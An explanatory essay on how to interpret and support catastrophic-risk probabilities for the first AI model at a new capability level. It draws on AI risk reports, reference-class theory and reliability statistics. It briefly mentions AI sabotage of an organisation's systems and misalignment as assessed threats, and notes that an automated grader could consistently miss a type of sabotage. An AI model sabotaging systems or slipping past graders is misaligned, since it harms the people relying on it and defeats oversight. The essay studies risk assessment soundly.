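# What a safety probability means for the first AI model at a new capability level

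## The first model at a new level and the probability asked of it

Companies that build advanced AI models publish estimates of how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe, usually in words instead of numbers. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and called it the most capable it had trained. The accompanying *System Card* (2026) rates the model's alignment risk as "very low". Alignment risk means, roughly, the risk of catastrophic harm from the model acting against its developer's intentions.

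The rating looks like a probability. People also call the chance that a particular airliner will crash tomorrow very low, but they can base that on a count of many flights and very few crashes. Anthropic had no such count for Mythos 5, because it had never put a model that capable into use. This raises the question of what a probability could mean without such a count, and what could support it.

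The wording was also inconsistent for sixteen days. The system card's summary gave the rating as "low" and the detailed section gave it as "very low" until Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. A missing "very" is easier to overlook than a difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, so someone would probably have noticed the error sooner if the ratings had been numbers.

### Frontier models, capability levels and the documents about them

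Models like Mythos 5 are frontier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Each developer's frontier models form a lineage, a series that the company builds with similar methods.

For safety purposes, developers divide AI ability into capability levels, bands at which new harms become possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a slightly later model, explains the company's two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model is at "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It is at "CB-2" if it could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic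 risks, also sets a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if, for example, it could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Whether a model has reached a new capability level can be a close judgement. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A developer's most capable model so far may therefore still be at an old level. The first model at a new level is the harder case because the earlier models in its lineage lacked the capability that makes the new harm possible.

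A system card describes one model at its release, whereas a risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risk that its models pose, given its safeguards. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months. The first under its current policy, *Risk Report* (2026), was published in February and covers four threats. Anthropic rated sabotage by a model with access to an organisation's systems, and help with known chemical or biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible". It rated automated research "very low", and help with novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary table gives no figures for these ratings, and directly under it Anthropic described all four risks as "low".

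A safety case is more demanding, at least in theory. Buhl and colleagues define it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The system is presumed unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

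### Why a release decision calls for a probability

A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it, and to whom. It cannot show that a catastrophe is impossible, and it cannot wait for a track record, since only release would produce one. It therefore has to estimate the probability of harm and its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) defines risk by these same two parts, following the international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51.

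When a possible harm is enormous, small differences in its probability can greatly change the expected death toll. If the harm would kill ten million people, the expected toll is ten deaths at a probability of one in a million and ten thousand at one in a thousand, yet either probability could be described as "very low".

Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and that comparison needs a quantity or a substitute for one. A verbal rating is a partial substitute because it ranks risks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". A reader can tell from this that the risk rose, but not whether it rose by a tenth or tenfold.

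### Four things to fix

A claim about the probability that this model is safe can be right or wrong only once its author specifies the harm event, the period, the conditions of use, and the evidence or set-up on which the probability depends.

Authors differ on which harms count as a "catastrophe". Buhl and colleagues give the examples of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic reserves the word for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. An accident that killed 20,000 people would count under the first definition and probably not under the second, so the same model has a lower probability of catastrophe under Anthropic's definition without being any safer.

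The sabotage threat is even odder, because the harm Anthropic has in mind is itself a rise in probability. A model's actions make some later global catastrophe more likely, for instance by half. If sabotage raised the chance from 2% to 3%, nobody would see the change, so even a perfect historical record might not show whether the harm had occurred.

Some ratings may not be probabilities. Anthropic's August 2026 report equated risk with expected unmitigated harm, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi. That is the probability that the misbehaviour occurs, multiplied by the harm expected if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. If safeguards fail to stop a tenth of the harm, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that would kill a million people gives 100 expected deaths. So does a one-in-ten chance of an event that would kill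 10,000. The two risks are equal on this measure, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 100.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which a risk is unacceptable if the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per year. If that rate stays constant, the probability over ten years of use is about one in a million. The developer allows for a year of gains from better prompting and software tools, and for some further training. Once the model improves beyond that allowance, the case expires and the developer must write a new one.

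The probability of catastrophe depends on a model's users, permissions and safeguards as well as on the model itself. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Fable 5 was released to the general public with filters against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 went without them to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic noted that general release created new risks, including that the model could undermine research at other AI companies or decisions inside governments.

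The conditions also include what other companies do. Anthropic distinguishes between marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models, and absolute risk, which is the risk across the industry if all developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. A model's marginal risk can be low simply because the absolute risk is high.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February models had not changed. Anthropic had discovered that its assessment overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on models. It thought this gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but took the discovery as a sign that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

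That correction can be read in two ways. "Very low" may have fairly summarized what the company knew in February, and "low" what it knew in August, in which case both ratings can stand. Or there may have been a fact about how dangerous the February set-up was, which the company first got wrong. Anthropic's reason, that unknown problems now seem more likely, fits the first reading better, but its choice to correct the old rating fits the second. A complete statement has to specify which reading is meant.

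### Model N

In a hypothetical case with round numbers, Model N is the first model at its capability level. The 12 earlier models in its lineage were all at lower levels, and none has caused a catastrophe. The developer has put Model N through one million test runs, each a single use of the model on one task. The harm event did not occur in any of them, meaning that the model never took an action that would have caused the harm if the test had been real. The developer plans to deploy the model for a year and expects one billion runs in that time.

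The vague statement would be: "Catastrophic risk from Model N is very low." A complete version might read as follows.

> The probability is at most 1 in 10,000 that Model N, used through the developer's own service with filters and monitoring on, will within one year cause an event that kills 1,000 or more people. This probability is based on the test results, training records and experience with earlier models that the developer had on the day of release.

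The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and it is a thousand times more lenient than the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. But critics can now make specific objections to it, for example that customers will find a way around the filters or that 1,000 deaths is the wrong threshold.

The figure can then also be converted into a requirement on single runs. If each run has the same small probability *p* of causing the event, independently of the others, the probability of at least one event in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *n* × *p* when that product is small. With a billion runs a year, a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 requires *p* to be about 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion. A risk of one in a billion per run would give a probability of about 63% over the year, even though it sounds far safer than 1 in 10,000 per year.

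Assuming the runs are independent is generous, because they all use the same weights and one flaw could appear in many of them at once. The conversion still shows why a safety figure needs a stated unit.

### Decision, evidence and meaning

Discussions of ratings like "very low" tend to treat three questions as one: what decision the rating justifies, what evidence supports it, and what it means.

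A probability alone doesn't determine whether a model should be released. In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, people estimate likelihood and consequences in one stage and decide in another whether the risk is acceptable. The limit of 10⁻⁷ per year belongs to the second stage because it states how much risk someone is willing to tolerate, which can't be found by measuring a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision after an analysis that includes benefits as well as risks.

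Anthropic's decisions in the late summer of 2026 illustrate how loosely risk ratings and release decisions are connected. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" after a series of cybersecurity incidents, and disclosed a stronger internal system, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. On 1 September it released Mythos 5.1, also with a rating of "low". The rating alone does not explain why Anthropic released one model and not the other. There may be ordinary reasons; thezvi suggests that Model 2 could be specialised for internal work.

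A risk rating can be correct but badly supported. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model in February. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". This conclusion is about Anthropic's argument, so the risk may still be very low.

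METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable, but a developer in the position of Model N's has to decide before it has that evidence. Safety engineers would look for other evidence. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test planes did not crash.

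How useful this evidence is depends on what the probability means, and there are three main interpretations. The 1 in 10,000 could be a credence, which is the degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that someone holds based on the developer's evidence. It could be a propensity, which is the strength of a physical tendency in the model and its surroundings to produce the harm, whatever anybody knows about it. Or it could be a frequency, which is the share of cases in some reference class (a set of past cases like the new one) in which the harm occurred. The frequency interpretation is hard to apply to Model N because it is a single case whose most relevant reference class appears to be empty.

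## Reference classes and why the relevant one is empty

On the frequency interpretation, or frequentism, a probability is a proportion. A die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six because about a sixth of a long series of throws are sixes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, put this in mathematical form. Let A be the reference class (throws of the die) and B the outcome of interest (sixes). Then

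P(A, B) = lim Nₙ(A and B) / Nₙ(A) as *n* grows without end,

where Nₙ(A) is the number of As among the first *n* cases and Nₙ(A and B) is the number of those that are also Bs. The probability is the value on which the proportion settles as the series gets longer. Nobody can observe an infinite series, and Reichenbach treated it as an idealisation, like a point without width in geometry. In practice the proportion has to steady within a number of cases that people can actually observe.

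A probability of this kind is always the probability of an outcome within a reference class, such as a six among throws of this die. Strictly speaking, the next throw has no probability of its own. Reichenbach called the probability of a single case "fictitious". People apply the figure for the class to a single member because doing so is a good policy. For example, someone who always bets against a six will win five-sixths of the time.

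The policy depends on making many bets, although they don't have to be alike. Reichenbach thought the many small events of everyday life would be enough. A developer could likewise treat the release of Model N as one of the thousands of bets it makes. But this is less comforting when a single loss could outweigh all the winnings, and the developer would still need a probability for this particular bet.

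### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Direct inference is the philosophers' term for reasoning from how common a trait is in a class to the probability that one member has it. If 5% of dogs have fleas, one may infer a 5% probability that Flint, a neighbour's dog, has them. Thorn gives this example in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* and notes that insurers, weather forecasters and doctors widely use this kind of reasoning.

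But Flint is also a small dog, a brown dog and a dachshund, and fleas may be more common in some of these classes than in others. This is the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) states it for an individual who belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other. If the outcome's frequency in S₁ differs from its frequency in S₂, the data give the individual no unique probability.

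The definition leaves out nested classes because there is a standard way to choose between them. The English logician John Venn set out its main elements in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), and Reichenbach gave it its usual form, which is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For example, if there are reliable figures for dachshunds, they replace the figures for dogs.

Choosing the narrowest class would not be enough. The narrowest class contains only Flint, and the frequency of fleas in it is either 0 or 1. Requiring reliable statistics rules out that class, since nobody has yet observed whether Flint has fleas, but it doesn't rule out a rigged class. As Thorn points out, "Flint, plus every dachshund that died before the age of twelve" is narrower than "dachshunds", but it would be a terrible basis for predicting how long Flint will live. Thorn complains that later theorists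 mostly postponed this difficulty by appealing to an unexplained notion of which properties are suitable for such inferences.

### Model N's classes

Model N belongs to many reference classes. It is a language model, and none of the thousands of earlier language models has caused a catastrophe. It is the thirteenth member of its lineage, and none of the 12 earlier members has caused one either. It is a new technology, like the printing press and the atomic bomb. It is also the first model at its capability level, so that class has no earlier examples.

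Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics. There are no statistics for the new capability level, so the rule, taken literally, selects the model's lineage, if 12 cases count as reliable statistics. The frequency of catastrophe in the lineage is 0 out of 12, which makes the probability for Model N zero. That is less cautious than Anthropic's "very low but not negligible."

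The lineage is a bad reference class because its models lack the capability that prompted the question. Suppose that the new level is CB-2, at which a model could replace scarce weapons experts. None of the 12 earlier models could do this, so their record is almost no evidence about this threat. Broader classes, such as all language models or all new technologies, are no better, because most language models are much weaker than the 12 and most new technologies can't design anything.

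Every case is unique if described in enough detail, but insurers can still estimate probabilities. Roth and Tolbert discuss an insurer that wants to know the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No one else is identical to Alice in every way, but the insurer can ignore her taste in music, keep her age, weight and medical conditions, and still find plenty of people to count. To find cases to count for Model N, the developer first has to ignore its capability, which is the feature that matters most.

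The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that a proper reference class is homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it changes the frequency of the outcome. The lineage passes this test on its record so far, because the rate of catastrophe is zero in every subset of the 12 models. Statistics alone therefore can't show that capability matters. The reason for distrusting the lineage is causal. A model can't give away a recipe that it is unable to produce, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about a model that can.

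Capability levels are also lines that developers draw across what may be a continuous scale, and the best of the 12 may be only slightly less able than Model N. But using that similarity to estimate Model N's risk requires an assumption about how fast risk rises with capability, and that assumption isn't itself a frequency. Reichenbach thought that people struggle to choose a reference class for political events because they know so little about the statistical laws of politics. People know even less about the statistical laws of advanced AI.

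### Conflicting, thin and empty classes

People use the phrase "reference class problem" for several predicaments, and the remedies differ.

Classes conflict when there are plenty of data that point in different directions. Suppose that 60% of small-breed dogs live to be twelve, that only 40% of boarhounds do, and that Flint is both. If there are no figures for small boarhounds, Reichenbach's advice was to draw no conclusion until someone collects them. Thorn finds this too strict and thinks it reasonable to conclude that the probability is between 40% and 60%. In a separate paper, *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn goes further and offers a formula. If the two frequencies are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the combined probability is

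*r*₁*r*₂ / (*r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)).

For Flint this gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.24), or 50%. If both classes had a frequency of 60%, the formula would give 69%, because it treats them as two pieces of evidence for the same conclusion. That seems doubtful when the two classes share most of their members, but the formula at least shows that conflicting data can still be informative.

A class is thin when it has some members but too few to rely on. In two years there may be four models at Model N's level. Four cases can produce a frequency of 0 or 25% but nothing in between, such as 1 in 10,000. The philosopher Henry Kyburg dealt with thin data by using ranges. Under his rule, the narrow class overrides the broad one only if the broad class's figure falls outside the range of values possible for the narrow one. In Thorn's example, 25% of Californians have a university degree, and the best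 available figure for southern Californians is "between 10% and 40%", so Kyburg's rule allows 25% to be used for a particular southern Californian. A thin class also tends to gain members over time.

An empty class has no frequency, because the calculation would be zero divided by zero. Reichenbach's axioms for probability explicitly require a class with members, and *Note on Probability Implication* (Reichenbach, 1941) explains what happens when the class is empty. In formal logic, any general statement about the members of an empty class is true by default. If there are no earlier models at Model N's level, it is true both that all of them caused a catastrophe and that none did. Each outcome then has a probability of 1, and because the two outcomes exclude each other, the rule for adding probabilities gives a total of 2.

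The logician S. C. Kleene had pointed out this kind of difficulty while refereeing for a journal. Reichenbach solved it by letting probabilities in an empty class take any value, including values above 1 and below 0, and he accepted that the formulas then "actually state nothing". A developer who claimed to base Model N's risk on the past frequency at its capability level could therefore put the probability at 0.0001, 0.5 or 7 with equal justification.

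The remedies for conflicting and thin classes don't carry over. Thorn's formula needs a frequency for each of the two classes. Nobody had counted small boarhounds, but people had counted small dogs and had counted boarhounds, whereas nobody has seen Model N's capability in any combination. Kyburg's method gives an empty class the range from 0 to 1, which can't override any figure from a broader class. The answer then goes back to the lineage's 0 out of 12, as if the new capability made no difference. (Thorn argues on other grounds that Kyburg's condition lets too many inferences through.)

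Model N will become the first member of the class when it is deployed. At the end of the year, the frequency of catastrophe at its capability level will be 1 if it caused a catastrophe and 0 if it didn't. Neither figure is available on the day of release, and only 0 is close to 1 in 10,000, by coincidence.

### How much the choice matters

Many forecasters would use a broad class anyway, on the grounds that a rough base rate is a better starting point than a hunch. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried this for AGI (artificial general intelligence) that exceeds human abilities. Such a system is unprecedented, so Freitas-Groff collected frequencies and estimates from several classes to which it might loosely belong. These are the results over a fifty-year period:

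| Reference class | What the percentage measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.07% |
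| Known extinction risks, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff's starting probability that AGI will cause human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes.

The estimate in each row also depends on further choices. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff's method adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record. For 81 inventions this gives 0.5 / 82, or 0.61%. Grouping the same inventions into about seven categories raises the figure to 6.33%. In the row for species, using a geometric mean instead of an ordinary average lowers the result from 6.7% to 0.5%.

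Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side answers with its favourite class and nobody changes their mind. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that one can at least see which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, someone who thinks mainly of what humans did to other animals will be more worried than someone who thinks of asteroids.

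This helps locate a disagreement but doesn't settle it. These figures concern human extinction from AGI, so they don't transfer directly to Model N, whose harm event is far smaller. But the spread would be a serious problem for any release decision. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, an AI system would pass if the developer compared it to asteroids and fail if they compared it to inventions.

### Whether other interpretations avoid the problem

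Abandoning frequentism may not avoid the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek, from whom Roth and Tolbert adapt their definition, argued in 2007 that versions of the other main interpretations of probability have reference class problems of their own.

On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so the probability of rolling a four with a fair die is 1 in 6. But someone has to decide what the cases are. If they are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", Model N's risk is 1 in 2. If they are "catastrophe through sabotage", "catastrophe through misuse" and "no catastrophe", it is 2 in 3. On the logical interpretation, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, which depends on the evidence one includes. On propensity theories that tie a probability to a repeatable set-up, someone has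 to decide which features belong to the set-up, for example whether it includes the model's filters and users.

Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as credences, can avoid the reference class problem if they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. A developer who puts Model N's risk at one in a billion and a critic who puts it at one in two can then both be rational. Hájek called accounts like this "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why anyone should use such numbers as a guide. If subjectivists add that beliefs should match known frequencies, they again have to choose which reference class to take the frequencies from.

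In the same dispute in medicine, Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat a probability for an individual patient as a credence, partly to avoid reference class problems. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that this misidentifies the issue, because the hard part is deciding which objective considerations matter. Anyone who calls the figure for Model N a credence still has to make that decision.

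Thorn considers the reference class problem less damaging. He objects that people who call it fatal to objective direct inference usually describe the problem without showing that it is fatal, and that Hájek's scepticism about direct inference relies on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version. This is a reasonable defence of direct inference where relevant statistics exist.

Hájek thought the metaphysical half of the reference class problem could be dissolved. This half of the problem is that one event seems to have many probabilities, and nothing makes any of them the real one. He argued that probability is fundamentally conditional, so it always relates an outcome to a condition. The probability of catastrophe given that a model belongs to the lineage and the probability given that it is at Model N's level are different quantities, so they can differ without contradiction, just as London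 can be at different distances from Paris and Rome.

Textbooks usually define a conditional probability by dividing one unconditional probability by another. Hájek treated conditional probability as basic. This allows for a probability of catastrophe given a new capability level even though there are no past cases to divide by, but it doesn't provide the number.

The other half is an epistemological problem. A person who has to act must decide which of these conditional probabilities to act on, and Hájek conceded that this problem remains. For Model N, the natural choice is the probability given everything the developer knows about the model, including its new capability, but there are no past cases to count for it.

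### Predictions about many cases

Roth and Tolbert found a partial solution to the reference class problem for people who make many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two computer programs that estimate the probability that a discharged patient will return within 12 weeks. Both programs are right on average for every group the hospital has checked, but their estimates for many individual patients differ widely. The choice of program matters because nurses' home visits are scarce and go to the patients at highest risk.

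The hospital can use the disagreement to define a new reference class, made up of all patients to whom the first program gives a clearly lower probability of return than the second. Suppose the first program predicts a return rate of 10% for this group, the second predicts 30%, and 28% actually come back. Correcting the first program's predictions for this group makes it more accurate overall. At least one of the programs was bound to need correcting, because their predictions were 20 points apart and the true rate had to be at least 10 points away from one of them.

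The hospital then looks for the next group on which the programs disagree. Roth and Tolbert measure accuracy by the squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, with a return counted as 1 and no return as 0. Each correction lowers this error by at least a certain amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process eventually ends, with the programs giving nearly the same predictions for almost all patients. If both start with a squared error of at most 0.1, about 34,000 cases are enough to bring them within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of patients, with 95% confidence.

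Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that this doesn't give any individual patient a unique probability, since a patient can still be among the 5% about whom the programs disagree. The method does prevent large, widespread disagreement that no data can resolve, which is very useful to a hospital or an insurer.

Suppose that the developer's forecasting method gives Model N a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and a critic's method gives it 1 in 10. Both methods gave figures close to zero for the 12 earlier models, and both look fine so far. They disagree about models at Model N's level, which have no recorded outcomes, so the track record can't yet show that either method is wrong.

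The required precision would be a problem even if new models were as common as hospital patients. A tolerance of 5 percentage points is 500 times as large as a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the tolerance were 1 in 10,000 and the other settings stayed the same, Roth and Tolbert's formula would require about 95 trillion cases. Only Model N's own runs are available in large numbers, and the developer has a million of them from testing.

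## What failure-free test runs can and cannot show

Although Model N is a single object, its test runs have a frequency of failure. That frequency doesn't show how often models built the same way are dangerous. Suppose a mint has a new machine that has struck only one coin. Someone who tosses the coin ten thousand times will learn quite precisely how often it lands heads, but not how often the machine makes biased coins. Similarly, a count of test runs can support the claim that Model N causes the harm event in at most a certain share of runs on tasks like those in the tests. Only a count of models could support the claim that at most a certain share of models built this way are dangerous. A developer would want the second claim if it suspected a danger that test runs can't reveal.

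The developer can use the number of runs in a year to convert Model N's failure rate per run into a yearly probability, but only for harms that happen within one run. If a group built a weapon with the help of 200 innocent-looking conversations, no single run would count as the failure.

### The rule of three

A clean record doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, because a very low rate would usually produce the same record. Statisticians instead ask how high the rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual threshold for surprise is 5%:

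(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean runs, known as the rule of three.

For the 12 harmless models in Model N's lineage, the exact equation gives an upper bound of about 22%. The shortcut gives 25% because it is less accurate for small *n*. For the million clean test runs, the upper bound is 3 in a million per run, which still allows 3,000 events in a billion runs.

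*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is easily mistaken for a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. The paper uses the example of human drivers in the United States, who have about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality, which is 3 divided by the human rate.

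### Laplace's rule

Anyone who wants a probability instead of a bound needs a starting opinion about *p*. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trial. After *n* clean runs, each value has a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average value of *p*, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, is

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2).

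For 12 harmless models, this gives a probability of 1 in 14, or about 7%, that a thirteenth model of the same kind will cause a catastrophe. (Whether Model N is of the same kind is a separate question.) For a million clean runs, it gives a probability of about one in a million per run, or 1,000 expected events in a billion runs.

These figures depend heavily on what was assumed before testing. With no trials at all, Laplace's rule gives a one-half probability of catastrophe on the first run, which hardly anyone believes about an untested model. The seemingly neutral assumption that all failure rates are equally likely means starting out almost certain that the model is dangerous, with only a one-in-a-million chance that its failure rate is below one in a million.

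### Three trillion clean runs

The rule of three also gives the number of clean runs needed to support a claim, which is about 3 divided by the failure rate the developer wants to rule out. For a 99.9% chance of no event in a billion runs, the rate must be near 10⁻¹², so the developer needs about 3 × 10¹² clean runs. That is three million times as many as it has, and as many as it expects in 3,000 years of use. The limit of 1 in 10,000 per year would require ten times as many runs.

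Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They considered an observer who has no prior opinion about the software and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is then *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so it has an even chance of running for another *t*₀ hours. For the observer to give it an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failing. If the same formula is applied to runs instead of hours, Model N's million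 clean runs give it about a 0.1% chance of completing another billion without an event.

An observer who starts with a more favorable opinion of the system will end with more confidence in it, but most of that confidence comes from the opinion rather than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests a system for a thousand hours without failure and wants an even chance of a million more must already have believed it was roughly that reliable. They looked for evidence that could justify such a belief, including the record of the development method, mathematical proofs and gradual changes to trusted designs. They concluded that this evidence helps but usually falls far short of what is needed. Even if engineers built an ultra-reliable system, they wouldn't know it until after a great deal of use.

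Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had not claimed a fixed limit on what tests can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, although later authors often cited this argument as if it set one. They said that what is feasible depends on the system and the budget. Cheap computing had already made very long simulated tests possible, but such tests shift the doubt to the test software and to whatever decides whether a run failed. If Model N's developer could afford three trillion runs, it would need an automated grader to check them, and if the grader always missed one type of sabotage, that sabotage could be common without being recorded as a failure.

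An alternative is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines of the time assumed that safety-critical software could never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability. For Model N, these mechanisms are filters and monitoring. If the model attempts the harmful action in 3 runs per million and the safeguards miss one attempt in a million, the combined rate is 3 per trillion runs. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the safeguards are no more likely to fail when the model does. Experiments have found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

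### Starting from a partly specified opinion

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to let assessors use prior evidence without overstating what they know. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities using the test results. Few assessors can justify such detailed prior probabilities. In the conservative method, assessors state only the parts they can defend, consider every full set of prior probabilities consistent with those parts, and use the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

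In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. After *n* clean runs, the lowest possible confidence that the rate is below a less demanding bound *b* is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

In the worst case, a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one only just misses the bound, which makes them hardest to tell apart. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the self-driving cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million failure-free miles, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. With 10% prior confidence, the assessor needs 476 million.

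Suppose Model N's developer is 90% confident, before testing, that the rate of the harm event is at most 10⁻¹³ per run. To become 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻¹², the developer needs about 830 billion clean runs, well under three trillion. But the million runs it has would raise its confidence by less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. No amount of clean testing would support a claim that the rate is below the goal of 10⁻¹³.

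A more cautious assessment also requires more failure-free runs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many such runs would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. Under Laplace's assumption, the answer is 4,602. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this assumption gives to three broad ranges of failure rates, the number rises to 46,861 in one of their examples.

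The method gives a stronger guarantee if the system might be perfect, meaning it would never fail however long it ran. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that Model N would never cause the harm event under the planned conditions, and assumes nothing about how often it would do so otherwise. After a million clean runs, the chance that the next million will also be clean is at least 97.4%, but the lower bound for the next billion is only 90.1%.

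This difference supports releasing a model in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the idea to aircraft. Flight tests before certification might cover only a thousand flights, while the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million. Regulators can first ask for confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and then use a clean record from those months to justify the next period with a larger fleet. But in the example of Model N, the guarantee for the first million runs still allows a 2.6% chance of the harm event, which is 263 times the yearly limit of 1 in 10,000.

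### Extrapolating from near misses

All these calculations treat a test run as a pass or a fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure how close the model came to failing by estimating each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that the model will respond to it with the unwanted behaviour. This can distinguish a query with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand from one at one in a billion, even if both got safe answers in the test.

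The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier queries. At high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to estimate the score of the worst query in a much larger deployment.

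The main experiments used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. This accuracy is impressive for behaviour that may not have appeared in the tests. However, a factor of ten is the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which could decide whether Model N is released.

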